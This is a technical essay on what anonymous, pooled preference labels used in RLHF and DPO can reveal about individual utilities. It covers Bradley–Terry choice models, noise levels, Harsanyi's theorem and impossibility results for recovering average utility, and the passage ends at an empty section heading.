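# What anonymous, pooled preference labels reveal about individual preferences

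## Preference labels, choice frequencies and identifiability

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people value from the choices they make. Its best-known use is training chatbots. A developer shows people two responses to the same prompt, asks which is better, and adjusts the model to produce responses more like the ones they choose. Each recorded choice is a preference label, and the people who make these choices are called labellers or annotators. Developers ask for comparisons rather than scores because most readers find it easier to say which of two paragraphs they prefer than to decide whether a paragraph deserves a six or a seven.

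Labellers disagree, and the training data usually don't record who chose what, so for each question we know only the share of people who chose each answer. That share shows which response is more popular, but it may not show which does people more good, because a response that most people slightly prefer may be much worse for the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a company that tunes a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers have high incomes and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. After training, the chatbot mentions the grant less often, which benefits the majority slightly but deprives poorer students of information they depend on.

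To weigh that small gain against that large loss, we need numbers for how much each person values each response. Economists call these numbers utilities, and the usual measure of total welfare in this literature is average utility across the population. Since the labels record choices and not utilities, an analyst has to infer the utilities from the choices. The problem of identifiability is how much the analyst can infer, even with unlimited labels.

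### From labels to a reward model

A query here is a question put to labellers about which of two responses to a prompt is better. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe a collection process that became the template. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The team then split each ranking into 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. Contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

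With that much disagreement, developers have to decide which labels to keep. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) kept the three annotations on each task that agreed most with each other, then averaged and rounded them into a single label. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent systems train on the majority vote. Both practices discard dissenting choices before training. An analyst who knows the exact share of annotators who chose each response on every query therefore has more information than many developers, and those developers can't infer anything from the labels that the analyst can't.

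Getting from choices to numbers requires an assumption about how people choose. Most of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Let a person's utility difference on a query be how much more that person values the first response than the second. Under the model, the person chooses the first response with probability

σ(utility difference), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

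Someone with a utility difference of 0 between two responses chooses each half the time. A difference of +1 gives a 73% chance of choosing the first response, +3 gives 95%, and −1 gives 27%. The stronger a person's preference, the more consistently they pick the same response. This is a substantive claim about people, and every conversion of a percentage into a utility below depends on it.

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward. Developers fit it by minimising cross-entropy, which penalises each comparison by −log σ(reward of the chosen response − reward of the rejected one). The penalty is about 0.13 if the chosen response's reward is 2 higher than the rejected one's, and about 2.13 if it is 2 lower.

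Now suppose a share p of labellers chooses the first response on some query, and let d be the model's reward gap between the two responses. The average penalty on that query is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d)).

The penalty's slope in d is σ(d) − p, so the penalty is lowest where σ(d) = p, or d = log(p/(1 − p)). Training therefore pushes the reward gap towards the value at which one Bradley–Terry chooser would reproduce the observed share. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove more generally that the expected loss is, up to constants, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of mismatch between two probability distributions) between the observed shares and the model's predictions. For a given mix of queries, the best fit therefore depends on the labellers only through those shares.

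### RLHF and DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, puts the reward model to work in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good responses. They then collect comparisons between its outputs and fit a reward model. Finally they train the language model by reinforcement learning to produce responses with high reward, subject to a penalty for drifting from the model they started with. In symbols, they look for the policy π, the model's distribution over responses, that maximises

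expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the starting model, KL is the same divergence as before and β sets the price of drift. The penalty matters because the reward model is only trustworthy near the kind of text on which developers trained it.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to the problem above: the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref · exp(reward/β). Solving for the reward gives

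reward = β log(π/π_ref) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. This leaves a cross-entropy loss in which the language model's probabilities replace the reward, and developers can minimise this loss directly on the labels.

RLHF and DPO are nearly equivalent for this question, despite considerable engineering differences, because both fit a Bradley–Terry model of a single chooser to everyone's labels. If the labels leave something about the population undetermined, switching between the two methods will not determine it.

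### The choice frequency of a mixed population

Suppose each person follows the Bradley–Terry model but people have different utilities. The choice frequency of a query is the share of the labelling population that chooses the first response, in the limit of many labels. It equals

the average over people of σ(that person's utility difference).

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) writes it this way for a population made up of types, groups of people who share the same utilities. The average is over the people who label the query. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) makes that explicit by letting each person's share of the labels vary from query to query. We assume the simplest case here, in which developers draw labellers at random from the population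 for every query.

The difficulty appears in a small example with two equally common types of people. On one query, type A has a utility difference of +3 and type B has −1, so the average is (3 − 1)/2 = +1. Type A chooses the first response 95.3% of the time and type B 26.9% of the time, so the choice frequency is about 61%.

An analyst who reads 0.61 as the behaviour of a single person computes log(0.61/0.39), which is about 0.45. The true average is 1. The estimate has the right sign in this case, since the first response is better on average, but it is less than half the true size.

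The loss comes from the shape of σ, which flattens as preferences grow stronger. Type A already chooses the first response 95% of the time, so a stronger preference can barely raise that frequency. If type A's difference were +6, the average difference would rise from 1 to 2.5, but the choice frequency would rise only from 0.61 to 0.63, and the difference the analyst infers from it only from 0.45 to 0.55.

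With three or more responses, choice frequencies can also show that a population is mixed. Under a single Bradley–Terry chooser, the reward gap between the first and third responses is the sum of the gap between first and second and the gap between second and third. Suppose half the population, type A, values each of three responses 3 units more than the next, and the other half, type B, values each 1 unit less than the next. In both neighbouring pairs, the earlier response is then chosen 61% of the time. A single chooser with those frequencies would prefer the first response to the third 71% of the time, but this population does so only 56% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that one Bradley–Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of several. Pooled training then produces the closest available fit, and an analyst who checks it can detect the mismatch without learning what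 the types are.

### Identification and estimation

Having too few labels is an estimation problem, whereas an identification problem remains even with unlimited labels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes identification as the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from observationally equivalent alternatives.

Two populations with different preferences are observationally equivalent if they produce the same distribution of data. A quantity is identifiable if it takes the same value in every population equivalent to the true one. In the example, a population in which everybody has a utility difference of 0.45 is observationally equivalent, on that one query, to the half-and-half mixture of +3 and −1, because the first response receives 61% of the anonymous labels in both. The average utility difference is 0.45 in the first population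 and 1 in the second, so the share alone does not identify it. Determining whether more queries would identify it requires a proof.

Collecting more labels does not help with the single query, because it only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. With 100 labels, the 95% interval around the analyst's reading runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.85. With 10,000, it runs from about 0.41 to 0.49. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, state the point as a theorem that, given two observationally equivalent populations, any test of which one produced the labels errs at least half the time on one of them.

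The 72.6% agreement rate among the InstructGPT contractors is ambiguous in the same way. If all queries were alike, the disagreement could be noise, with every contractor favouring the same response but choosing it only 84% of the time. It could also come from a minority with a consistently different preference, with 84% of contractors almost always choosing one response and 16% almost always choosing the other.

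Some failures of identification are harmless. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the differences between rewards, and so the predicted choices, unchanged. The labels therefore cannot determine the reward's overall level. Rafailov and colleagues show that the shift does not change the best policy either, and Ouyang and colleagues set the level so that their contractors' demonstrations scored zero on average. But failing to identify average utility differences matters, because those differences determine which response is better for the population.

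Pukdee and colleagues find that the number of labels needed to estimate a reward depends on how large the gaps between responses are and how well the comparisons connect the responses to one another. Their bounds concern how fast a fitted reward approaches its target, not whether that target is the average of people's utilities.

### Four kinds of data

Whether two populations are observationally equivalent depends on what the data record. Populations that look identical in anonymous labels may look different once the analyst knows which labels came from the same person. The table shows what unlimited data would reveal on the +3/−1 query in four cases.

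| Data | What each entry records | What the +3/−1 query shows |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies only | query and choice | 61% choose the first response |
| Linked labels | query, choice and a code for the person | the same 61%; of people asked twice, 49% choose the first response both times |
| Labels tagged by type | query, choice and the person's type | 95% in type A, 27% in type B |
| Full individual records | many choices by each person on each query | each person's own probability, 95% or 27% |

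If each person gives only one label, the choice frequencies contain everything the choices can show about the population. Each label on a query is then an independent draw that favours the first response with probability equal to the choice frequency for that query. The probability of an entire dataset is a product of these frequencies and their complements, and depends on no other fact about the population. Two populations with the same frequencies on every query therefore give every possible dataset the same probability, so no algorithm can distinguish them from the choices alone.

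Linked labels break this limit because one person's choices are correlated. In the mixed population, 49% of people asked the query twice would choose the first response both times, against 37% if everybody had a utility difference of 0.45, assuming the second answer is a fresh judgement and not a memory of the first. Labels can be linked by a code that doesn't identify anyone by name, and some datasets already have such codes. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, which has four annotations on each of 10,461 response pairs from a pool of 227 annotators, an average of about 180 annotations per person. The InstructGPT rankings were also partly linked, since all the comparisons within one ranking came from one contractor. Ouyang's team kept those comparisons together during training to prevent overfitting, but the loss is still a sum over pairs, so the link has no effect on what the reward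 model would learn from unlimited data.

If labels are tagged by type, the analyst can invert σ within each type. A 95% share gives +3 and a 27% share gives −1, and an analyst who also knows that the types are equally common can compute the average, 1. Shirali and colleagues study a demanding version of this, in which a member of every type labels every query. If people who share a tag have different utilities, each type is itself a mixed population and the original problem recurs within it.

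An analyst with full individual records does not need types. Such records would require each person to answer each query often enough for the analyst to estimate that person's own choice probability. No real dataset comes near this. In the Community Alignment dataset, which *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces, 3,603 annotators gave a median of 67 comparisons each, spread over a median of 26 conversations. These labels are linked by annotator across many queries, with very little repetition of any one query.

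The full record is still useful as a benchmark. Because σ is strictly increasing, two different utility differences can never produce the same probability. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives a short formal proof of this. Each person's probability therefore determines that person's utility difference. Averaging +3 and −1 then gives the right answer, +1, provided a unit of utility means the same thing for both people.

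## What one person's choices reveal, and what adding people up requires

Even an analyst who knew everyone's exact choice probability on every query could not determine their utilities. Choices determine a person's utilities only up to a zero point and a unit, and both may differ between people. The zero points do not affect which response has the higher average utility, but the units can.

### What complete records leave open

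Labels cannot determine the overall level of a person's utilities, just as they cannot determine the overall level of a reward. We can add a different constant to each person's utilities without changing any choices, so choices show only how much better one response is for someone than another, not how well off that person is. This doesn't affect comparisons of average utility, because the constants shift the average by the same amount for every response to a prompt.

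The unit causes more trouble. The Bradley–Terry formula comes from a model in which a person adds a random error to the utility of each response and picks the larger total. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) writes this out with errors of scale τ from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on one side. The difference between two such errors follows a logistic distribution, so the person chooses the first response with probability

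σ(utility difference / τ).

Here τ is the person's noise level, and setting it to 1 gives the usual formula. Someone with a utility difference of 3 and a noise level of 1 chooses the first response 95.3% of the time, and so does someone with a difference of 6 and a noise level of 2. A decisive person with mild preferences can therefore make the same choices as a hesitant person with strong ones. Asking them more questions doesn't help tell them apart, because every answer depends only on the ratio of utility difference to noise level.

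*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a model from psychology to suggest a plausible source for this noise. In the model, a person gathers noisy evidence until the running total reaches a boundary, b for one response or −b for the other. The total drifts at speed v, the utility difference between the responses, and the person chooses the first response with probability σ(2bv). A labeller who waits for twice as much evidence therefore has the same choice probabilities as one who cares twice as much, and their choices alone can't show which is which.

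Complete records determine the ratios between one person's utility differences. If someone's noise level stays the same and the log-odds of their choices are three times as large on one query as on another, the utility difference is also three times as large. The records can't determine the ratio between one person's utility differences and another's.

The two equally common types described earlier choose the first response 95.3% and 26.9% of the time. Each row of this table reproduces those percentages exactly.

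| Noise level, type A | Noise level, type B | Utility difference, type A | Utility difference, type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | 2 | +6 | −2 | +2 |
| 1 | 4 | +3 | −4 | −0.5 |

Changing type B's noise level from 1 to 4 makes the second response better on average, though nobody's choices have changed. The ranking reverses once type B's noise level is more than three times type A's. Doubling everyone's noise level doubles the average but doesn't change the ranking. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) point out in *The Sign Estimator* that, when the reward is linear in the responses' features, multiplying everyone's noise level by the same factor also doesn't change the set of policies that RLHF can reach, because a developer can offset the factor by adjusting the penalty for drift.

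### Harsanyi's theorem

By the middle of the twentieth century, many economists had stopped adding up utilities because they saw no sound way to measure them or compare them between people. John Harsanyi revived the practice in his 1955 paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, which derived the sum from premises about risk. Aouad et al. and Wojtowicz et al. both cite his theorem to justify their targets.

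The theorem is about lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. It assumes that every person ranks lotteries by expected utility, as does a planner who ranks them on society's behalf. It also assumes that the planner is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. The planner's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant. If the planner also treats people symmetrically, the weights are equal, and maximising the sum is the same as maximising the average.

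If the planner is indifferent whenever everyone is, the planner's utility can depend only on the list of individual expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is the midpoint of its values under the two lotteries, and so is the planner's. A biased coin gives the corresponding weighted average instead. The planner's utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the individual expected utilities plus a constant, because only functions of that form preserve averages in this way.

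The premise about shared indifference is hard to object to, since a planner who violates it prefers one option when every individual is indifferent. The premise that the planner maximises expected utility is more open to doubt. Suppose two patients need one kidney equally badly. Many people would rather toss a coin than hand it to one of them, but a planner who considers the two outcomes equally good and maximises expected utility must consider the coin toss no better than either outcome.

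The premise about individuals raises a difficulty specific to preference labels, because Harsanyi's framework and the Bradley–Terry model measure utility differently. In Harsanyi's framework, response B has a utility halfway between A's and C's if a person is indifferent between getting B for certain and a coin toss between A and C. In the Bradley–Terry model, B is halfway if the person chooses A over B as reliably as B over C. These two tests need not agree. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their utilities are over outcomes that are certain, whereas those in Harsanyi's theorem are over lotteries. The difference matters because a chatbot that samples its responses offers each user a lottery, and RLHF ranks policies by their expected reward.

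Symmetry also requires a common unit of utility, which the theorem doesn't supply. Multiplying one person's utilities by 4 doesn't change how they rank lotteries, and the planner's ranking also stays the same if that person's weight is cut to a quarter of what it was. "Equal weights" therefore has no meaning until we have a common unit.

### Comparing gains but not levels

Average utility requires us to compare gains between people. We have to know whether type A gains more from the first response than type B loses, but not which of them is better off. According to Maskin's summary in *A Theorem on Utilitarianism*, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977 that if a planner can compare gains between people but not levels of utility, any rule with several reasonable properties must be utilitarian. Echenique and colleagues see such comparisons as the way around Arrow's impossibility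 theorem, which shows that no voting procedure based on rankings alone satisfies a short list of basic requirements.

Maskin called the ban on comparing levels "somewhat arbitrary" and derived a similar theorem without it. The ban isn't arbitrary for preference labels, because they contain no information about levels. They also contain no common unit for gains, so the analyst has to add one.

To put people's utilities on a common scale, researchers usually assume that everyone has the same noise level. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* gives every annotator the same τ. Halpern and colleagues use one precision parameter for the whole population and restrict everyone's utilities to between 0 and 1. Aouad and colleagues draw everyone's errors from the same distribution and set the utility of one reference option to zero for everyone, which fixes the additive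 constants without changing any utility differences. Echenique and colleagues assume a shared boundary, which they describe as equivalent to a shared temperature in the Bradley–Terry model. Under any of these assumptions, one unit of utility is the difference at which a person chooses the better response with some fixed probability, which is 73% if τ is 1.

### Which goals the labels can support

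If everyone shares a noise level, the only unknowns left are the constants added to each person's utilities, and these rule out most alternatives to the average. Shirali and colleagues (Proposition 3.1) show this for rules that combine the types' utilities for a response into one score. If such a rule must rank responses the same way for every set of utilities consistent with the preference data, then under weak regularity conditions it must be affine, meaning a weighted sum of the utilities plus a constant.

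This excludes max-min, which picks the response under which the worst-off person does best, and Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities together. We can see why by giving types A and B different constants while keeping their differences at +3 and −1.

| Utilities of type A (first, second response) | Utilities of type B (first, second response) | Average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
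| 4, 1 | 2, 3 | 3 against 2 | 2 against 1 | 8 against 3 |
| 13, 10 | 1, 2 | 7 against 6 | 1 against 2 | 13 against 20 |

Each person makes the same choices in both rows. The first response has the higher average by 1 in both, but the minimum and the product are higher for the first response in the first row and for the second response in the second row. An analyst who uses either of those rules has to choose between the rows, and labels can't determine that choice, however many are collected.

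The proof generalises the table. Write the types' utilities for a response as a list r, and let f be the rule. Since the data allow us to add any list of constants c, the comparison between r₁ + c and r₂ + c must come out the same way for every c. Shirali and colleagues express this as

f(r₂ + c) − f(r₁ + c) = ψ(r₂ − r₁),

where ψ is a function of the differences alone. It follows that ψ(r + Δ) = ψ(r) + ψ(Δ), and a function with this property that is also continuous or monotone must be linear. The argument needs enough responses for utilities to take every value in some interval. Strictly, a requirement about rankings also permits any increasing function of a weighted sum, such as its exponential, but such a rule puts the responses in the same order.

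The proposition leaves the weights open. Shirali and colleagues choose equal weights because, they argue, weighting people unequally "requires strong justifications". The proposition also assumes that σ is the same function for every type. If noise levels can differ, we may multiply one type's utilities by any positive number, and a large enough number makes that type's preferences override everyone else's. The only weighted sums whose rankings stay the same under every such rescaling put all the weight on a single type. We can therefore count more than one type only because we assume they share a noise level.

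### Do people share a noise level?

There is some evidence that assuming equal noise across people is not a harmless simplification. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines annotators who rated the harmfulness of responses from 0 to 100. The less consistent annotators gave systematically more permissive ratings, so their inconsistency was not symmetric noise around a common mean. The study also simulated small labelling teams by repeatedly drawing five annotators per prompt and taking the majority judgement. Restricting the draw to the more consistent annotators changed the majority label on 17 prompts, and restricting it to the less consistent ones changed it on 11.

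Inconsistency alone doesn't prove that noise levels differ, because weak preferences also cause it. But if inconsistent people tend to favour the same side, the analyst's assumption about noise shifts the average towards or away from that side. For example, if the analyst assumes a higher noise level for permissive annotators but keeps their choice probabilities the same, their inferred preferences become stronger and the average moves towards permissiveness.

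Echenique and colleagues concede that unobserved differences in people's boundaries are "not harmless" for their method, which uses response times to measure how strongly people prefer one option. They suggest estimating a separate boundary for each observable group, such as people who share a task or interface, and note that the error stays small if boundaries vary little.

One can also defend equal noise as a moral convention. The nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth proposed counting the smallest improvement a person can notice as one unit, whoever the person is. Assuming that everyone has the same noise level does much the same with choice probabilities. This makes the average well defined, but it gives more influence to people who notice finer differences, and it isn't obvious that they deserve it. Another convention is to give everyone the same distance between their best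 and worst options. If our two responses were the only options, that would turn +3 and −1 into +1 and −1, and the responses would tie on average. A complete record of choices is compatible with either convention.

### Favouring people who are badly off

Halpern and colleagues give a simple case in which average utility seems to miss something. One response gives everybody a utility of 2, while another gives half the population 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but a planner who cares about equality would choose the first, which also has higher Nash welfare. To make that choice, the planner needs to know utility levels, not just differences. The labels show that half the people gain 1 and half lose 1 when we switch from the first response to the second, but not whether the losers fall from 2 to 1 or from 7 to 6.

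Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a partial way out by measuring each person's gain over a model that picks between the two responses at random. If a model gives the first response with probability q, a person's gain on that query is

utility difference × (q − 1/2).

The constants cancel when gains are measured relative to choosing at random, so a planner can require a minimum gain for everybody. On the +3/−1 query, always giving the first response produces a gain of 1.5 for type A and a loss of 0.5 for type B. If nobody may lose and this is the only query, the model has to choose at random. But if an equally common query reverses the two types' preferences, always giving the first response on both queries produces an average gain of 0.5 for each type.

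A rule that no one may do worse than under random choice also has the advantage of not depending on noise levels, because rescaling a person's utilities cannot turn a gain into a loss. Maximising the smallest gain does depend on them, since it compares gains between people. Under either rule, Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the solution maximises a weighted sum of utilities, with extra weight for people whom the minimum protects. They tested this on preferences fitted to 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment dataset. Maximising average utility left some annotators worse off than random choice would. Imposing a minimum prevented losses beyond the chosen limit but lowered average welfare, and a small number of people accounted for that decrease.

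These gains still measure only what the model does for each person, so a poor student and a rich one both start from zero. A planner could justify giving more weight to students who depend on the Pell Grant, but only by using facts from outside the labels, such as income.

### Defining the goal by choices

A planner could also define the goal in terms of choice probabilities instead of utilities. Borda count does this by ranking each response by its average probability of beating a sampled alternative. Proposition 3.1 does not apply to Borda count because each response's score also depends on people's utilities for other responses. Halpern and colleagues also describe maximal lotteries and Nash learning from human feedback. A maximal lottery is a random mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average in majority comparisons. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language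 model towards the same kind of equilibrium. Saravanan and colleagues define the population's overall leaning and the lasting disagreement within it without assuming a model of utility.

Borda count and maximal lotteries have the advantage that anonymous labels are enough to determine them. Counting choices can also discourage dishonesty, whereas people can gain influence by exaggerating if a developer adds up reported utilities. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that nobody benefits from misreporting if the rule depends only on which side each person takes on each query and never moves against a side that gains support.

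But goals based on choice probabilities don't avoid the problem of noise. Suppose the utility difference between two responses is +1 for half the population and −1 for the other half, so the responses are equally good on average. If the first group has a noise level of 1 and the second a noise level of 0.5, the groups choose the first response 73% and 12% of the time, respectively. The second response then wins with 57% of all choices, only because its supporters are more decisive. These goals also flatten strong preferences, so the students who depend on the Pell Grant can count for little more than people with a mild objection.

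## Why average utility cannot be recovered from choice frequencies

Even if everyone shares the same noise level, so that average utility is well defined, anonymous labels don't determine it, because populations with very different averages can produce the same choice frequencies. The averages can even have opposite signs, in which case the analyst cannot tell which response is better for the population, however many labels there are.

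### Two populations with the same choice frequency

In one population, everybody has a utility difference of +0.41 between two responses to a query. In another, 65% of people have a difference of +2.47 on the same query and 35% have −6. Most people in this second population clearly prefer the first response, but a large minority strongly objects to it.

| Group | Share of its population | Utility difference | Probability of choosing the first response | Share × probability | Share × difference |
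|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population, everyone | 100% | +0.41 | 60.1% | 0.601 | +0.41 |
| Second population, majority | 65% | +2.47 | 92.2% | 0.599 | +1.61 |
| Second population, minority | 35% | −6 | 0.2% | 0.001 | −2.10 |

The choice frequency is 0.60 in both populations, and a slight adjustment to +0.41 and +2.47 makes the two frequencies exactly equal. The average utility difference is +0.41 in the first population and about −0.5 in the second. A developer who wants to maximise average utility should therefore give the first response to one population and the second response to the other, even though both produce the same 60/40 split.

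This happens because σ is curved, so averaging σ over people gives a different result from applying σ to their average utility difference. If everyone in the second population had the average difference of −0.5, they would choose the first response 38% of the time, not 60%. If the minority's utility difference were −60 instead of −6, the average would fall to about −19, but the choice frequency would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

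A response that a majority mildly prefers can receive most of the labels no matter how strongly the minority objects to it. In an example from Aouad and colleagues, the first response gives 70% of people 1 unit more utility than the second, and gives the other 30% M units less. The first response receives more than 51% of the labels however large M is.

### Noiseless choices

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved an early version of the theorem (Theorem 3.4) for people who choose without noise. Each person always picks the response with the higher utility and tosses a coin if the two are tied. An algorithm receives unlimited comparisons of every pair of responses and computes a utility for each response, always giving the same output for the same data. Every such algorithm puts the responses' average utilities in the wrong order for at least one population.

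The proof uses two responses, a and b, and two populations. Everybody's utility for a is 0. In the first population, half the people value b at 3 and half at −1, so b's average is +1. In the second, half value b at 1 and half at −3, so b's average is −1. Half the people choose b in both populations, so the algorithm receives the same data and gives the same output. If it ranks b above a, it is wrong about the second population; otherwise, it is wrong about the first. An algorithm could be right half the time by tossing a coin, but that requires no data.

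The unrealistic choice model may be responsible for this result. Someone who never makes a mistake chooses the same way whether their utility difference is 3 or 0.01, so even a complete record of their choices would show only which response they prefer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a complete record would reveal the person's utilities up to a constant, as Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang note in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025). If the average still cannot be recovered from Bradley–Terry choices, the reason is that pooling the labels destroys information contained in each person's choices.

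### Bradley–Terry choices

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that no algorithm can reliably recover average utilities from choice frequencies (Theorem 2.2). The theorem assumes two equally common types of people who follow the Bradley–Terry model, and a dataset in which the share of labels for each response exactly matches its true probability. For any algorithm and any C, however large, there are utilities for which the squared distance between the algorithm's output and the true averages exceeds C. This holds even with the additive constant that most favours the algorithm, so the error doesn't come from the arbitrary zero point of the utilities.

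Their proof compares two populations that both choose a over b a third of the time. In one, everybody values b above a by log 2, or 0.69. In the other, the two types value b above a by

log κ and log((κ + 4)/(2κ − 1)),

where κ is a number the proof can make as large as it likes. The first type chooses a with probability 1/(1 + κ) and the second with probability (2κ − 1)/(3κ + 3). The average of these is 1/3 for every κ.

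With κ = 1,000, the utility differences are 6.91 and −0.69, and their average is 3.11, more than four times the average in the first population. As κ grows, the first type's difference increases without limit while the second type's stays close to −0.69, so the average also increases without limit. An algorithm must give the same answer for both populations, so its answer cannot be close to both averages when they are arbitrarily far apart.

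Both populations favour b on average, so this pair shows only that choice frequencies don't determine the size of the average. That size matters when a developer weighs reward against drift from the starting model. The 65/35 example shows that, for Bradley–Terry choices too, the frequencies don't determine which response is better on average.

### Every curved choice rule

The survey by Halpern and colleagues gives a more general form of the result. Suppose people choose the first response with probability F(utility difference), where F is increasing and treats the two responses symmetrically. Unless F is linear, choice frequencies cannot reliably identify the response with the higher average utility, even for one prompt with two responses.

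We can prove this by extending the mirror-image populations from the noiseless case. Let G(t) = F(t) − 1/2, so that symmetry means G(−t) = −G(t). If F isn't linear, there are two positive numbers a and b for which G(a)/a and G(b)/b differ. Give a share s of the population a utility difference of +a and everyone else −b, with s chosen so that

s · G(a) = (1 − s) · G(b).

The two groups' departures from 1/2 then cancel, so the choice frequency is exactly 1/2. The average utility difference is s · a − (1 − s) · b, which is nonzero because G(a)/a ≠ G(b)/b. Reversing everyone's preferences changes the sign of this average but leaves the choice frequency at 1/2. The original and reversed populations are therefore observationally equivalent, even though a different response has the higher average utility in each.

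For the Bradley–Terry model with a = 3 and b = 1, the share s is 33.8%. If that share of people have a utility difference of +3 and the rest have −1, the average is +0.35. Reversing all the signs makes the average −0.35. In both populations, the labels are distributed like tosses of a fair coin.

### What "not learnable" means

Shirali and colleagues prove a related theorem for any continuous choice model (Proposition 5.1). If there are at least two responses and two types, the ranking by average utility is "not learnable" from anonymous labels. "Learnable" here means that some algorithm can beat chance at finding the ranking by a fixed margin in every population, using a number of labels that may depend on the average utilities but not on how utilities vary around them.

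The proof dilutes a population with indifferent people. We give it here for two responses.

1. Suppose an algorithm exists that finds the better response with probability at least 1/2 + ε. Let N be enough labels for it to do so both when the average utility difference is +1 and when it is −1.
2. Build a population in which a share 1/γ of people have a utility difference of γ and everyone else is indifferent. The average is +1 whatever the value of γ.
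3. Indifferent people choose at random. The probability that even one of N labels comes from somebody with a preference is at most N/γ. If γ is 2N/ε, that probability is at most ε/2, and otherwise the dataset consists of N fair coin tosses.
4. The algorithm must therefore pick the first response with probability at least 1/2 + ε/2 when its data are nothing but coin tosses.
5. Repeating the argument with −γ in place of γ shows that, on the same coin tosses, it must pick the second response with probability at least 1/2 + ε/2. The two probabilities add up to more than 1, which is impossible.

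With more responses, the same argument applies to every possible ranking of them. Each ranking would need more than an equal share of the probability, so the shares would again add up to more than 1.

This proof leaves open whether unlimited labels would be enough. If 1% of people have a utility difference of +100 and the rest are indifferent, the choice frequency is 50.5%, and about 38,000 labels give a 95% confidence interval that just excludes 50%. If 0.1% have a difference of +1,000, the average is the same but the analyst needs about 3.8 million labels. Enough data would reveal the better response in both cases, but the analyst can't know in advance how much is enough. The mirror-image populations are a more serious obstacle because they produce exactly the same frequencies, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

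Shirali and colleagues give two more proofs. One uses a robust version of Arrow's theorem, and the other adapts the argument by Procaccia and colleagues to build populations with exactly the same choice frequencies.

### Straight lines and weak preferences

If σ were a straight line, the analyst could recover the average utility difference from choice frequencies. Suppose everyone's utility difference is between −6 and 6, and people choose the first response with probability 1/2 + (utility difference)/12. The choice frequency is then 1/2 + (average utility difference)/12, whatever the mixture of people. The two populations in the opening example would choose the first response 53% and 46% of the time, and the analyst could calculate both averages exactly.

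Gölz and colleagues trace this idea to a voting model that Caragiannis and Procaccia published in 2011. Each voter's utilities add up to 1, and the voter picks each option with probability equal to its utility, so the expected number of votes for an option equals its total utility. But a linear choice rule works only if utilities are bounded, because probabilities cannot exceed 1. If some people's preferences are too strong for that bound, the rule has to become nonlinear.

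The logistic curve is nearly straight around zero, so the theorem matters much less if all preferences are weak. Any population's average and choice frequency together are a weighted average of points on the curve, so the possible combinations fill the region enclosed by the curve and the straight lines between its points. We can use that region to calculate which averages are consistent with a choice frequency of 60%, and how high the frequency must be to guarantee that the first response is better on average.

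| Largest utility difference anyone has, in either direction | Averages that fit a choice frequency of 60% | Frequency above which the first response must be better on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 to 0.44 | 50.5% |
| 3 | 0.22 to 0.95 | 56% |
| 6 | −0.56 to 2.38 | 66% |
| 20 | −5.5 to 10.3 | 83% |

If no one's utility difference between the two responses is larger than 1, treating a 60% share as one person's choice frequency gives nearly the right average difference. If the limit is 6, a 70% share shows which response has the higher average utility, but a 60% share doesn't. With no limit, any frequency strictly between 0 and 1 is compatible with any average, because a tiny group with an extreme preference can move the average to any value while barely changing the frequency.

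To use this table, an analyst must know how strong the strongest preferences are, and the frequencies don't reveal that. Gölz and colleagues limit utilities to between 0 and 1 and multiply their differences by a constant β, which corresponds to the largest difference in the table. They prove that if each person gives one comparison, then for any positive β no method can guarantee the best achievable average utility, and that the worst-case loss grows with β.

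### If everyone is alike

The average is also easy to recover if everyone has the same utilities, because the analyst can invert σ. Procaccia and colleagues note that, with a single annotator, the usual reward-model fit converges to the true utilities as the number of comparisons grows.

One query cannot confirm that people are alike. With three or more responses, we can check whether the reward gaps between them add up. If they don't, people differ or the choice model is wrong. But some mixed populations pass this check, so passing doesn't confirm that people are alike.

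### More queries about the same responses

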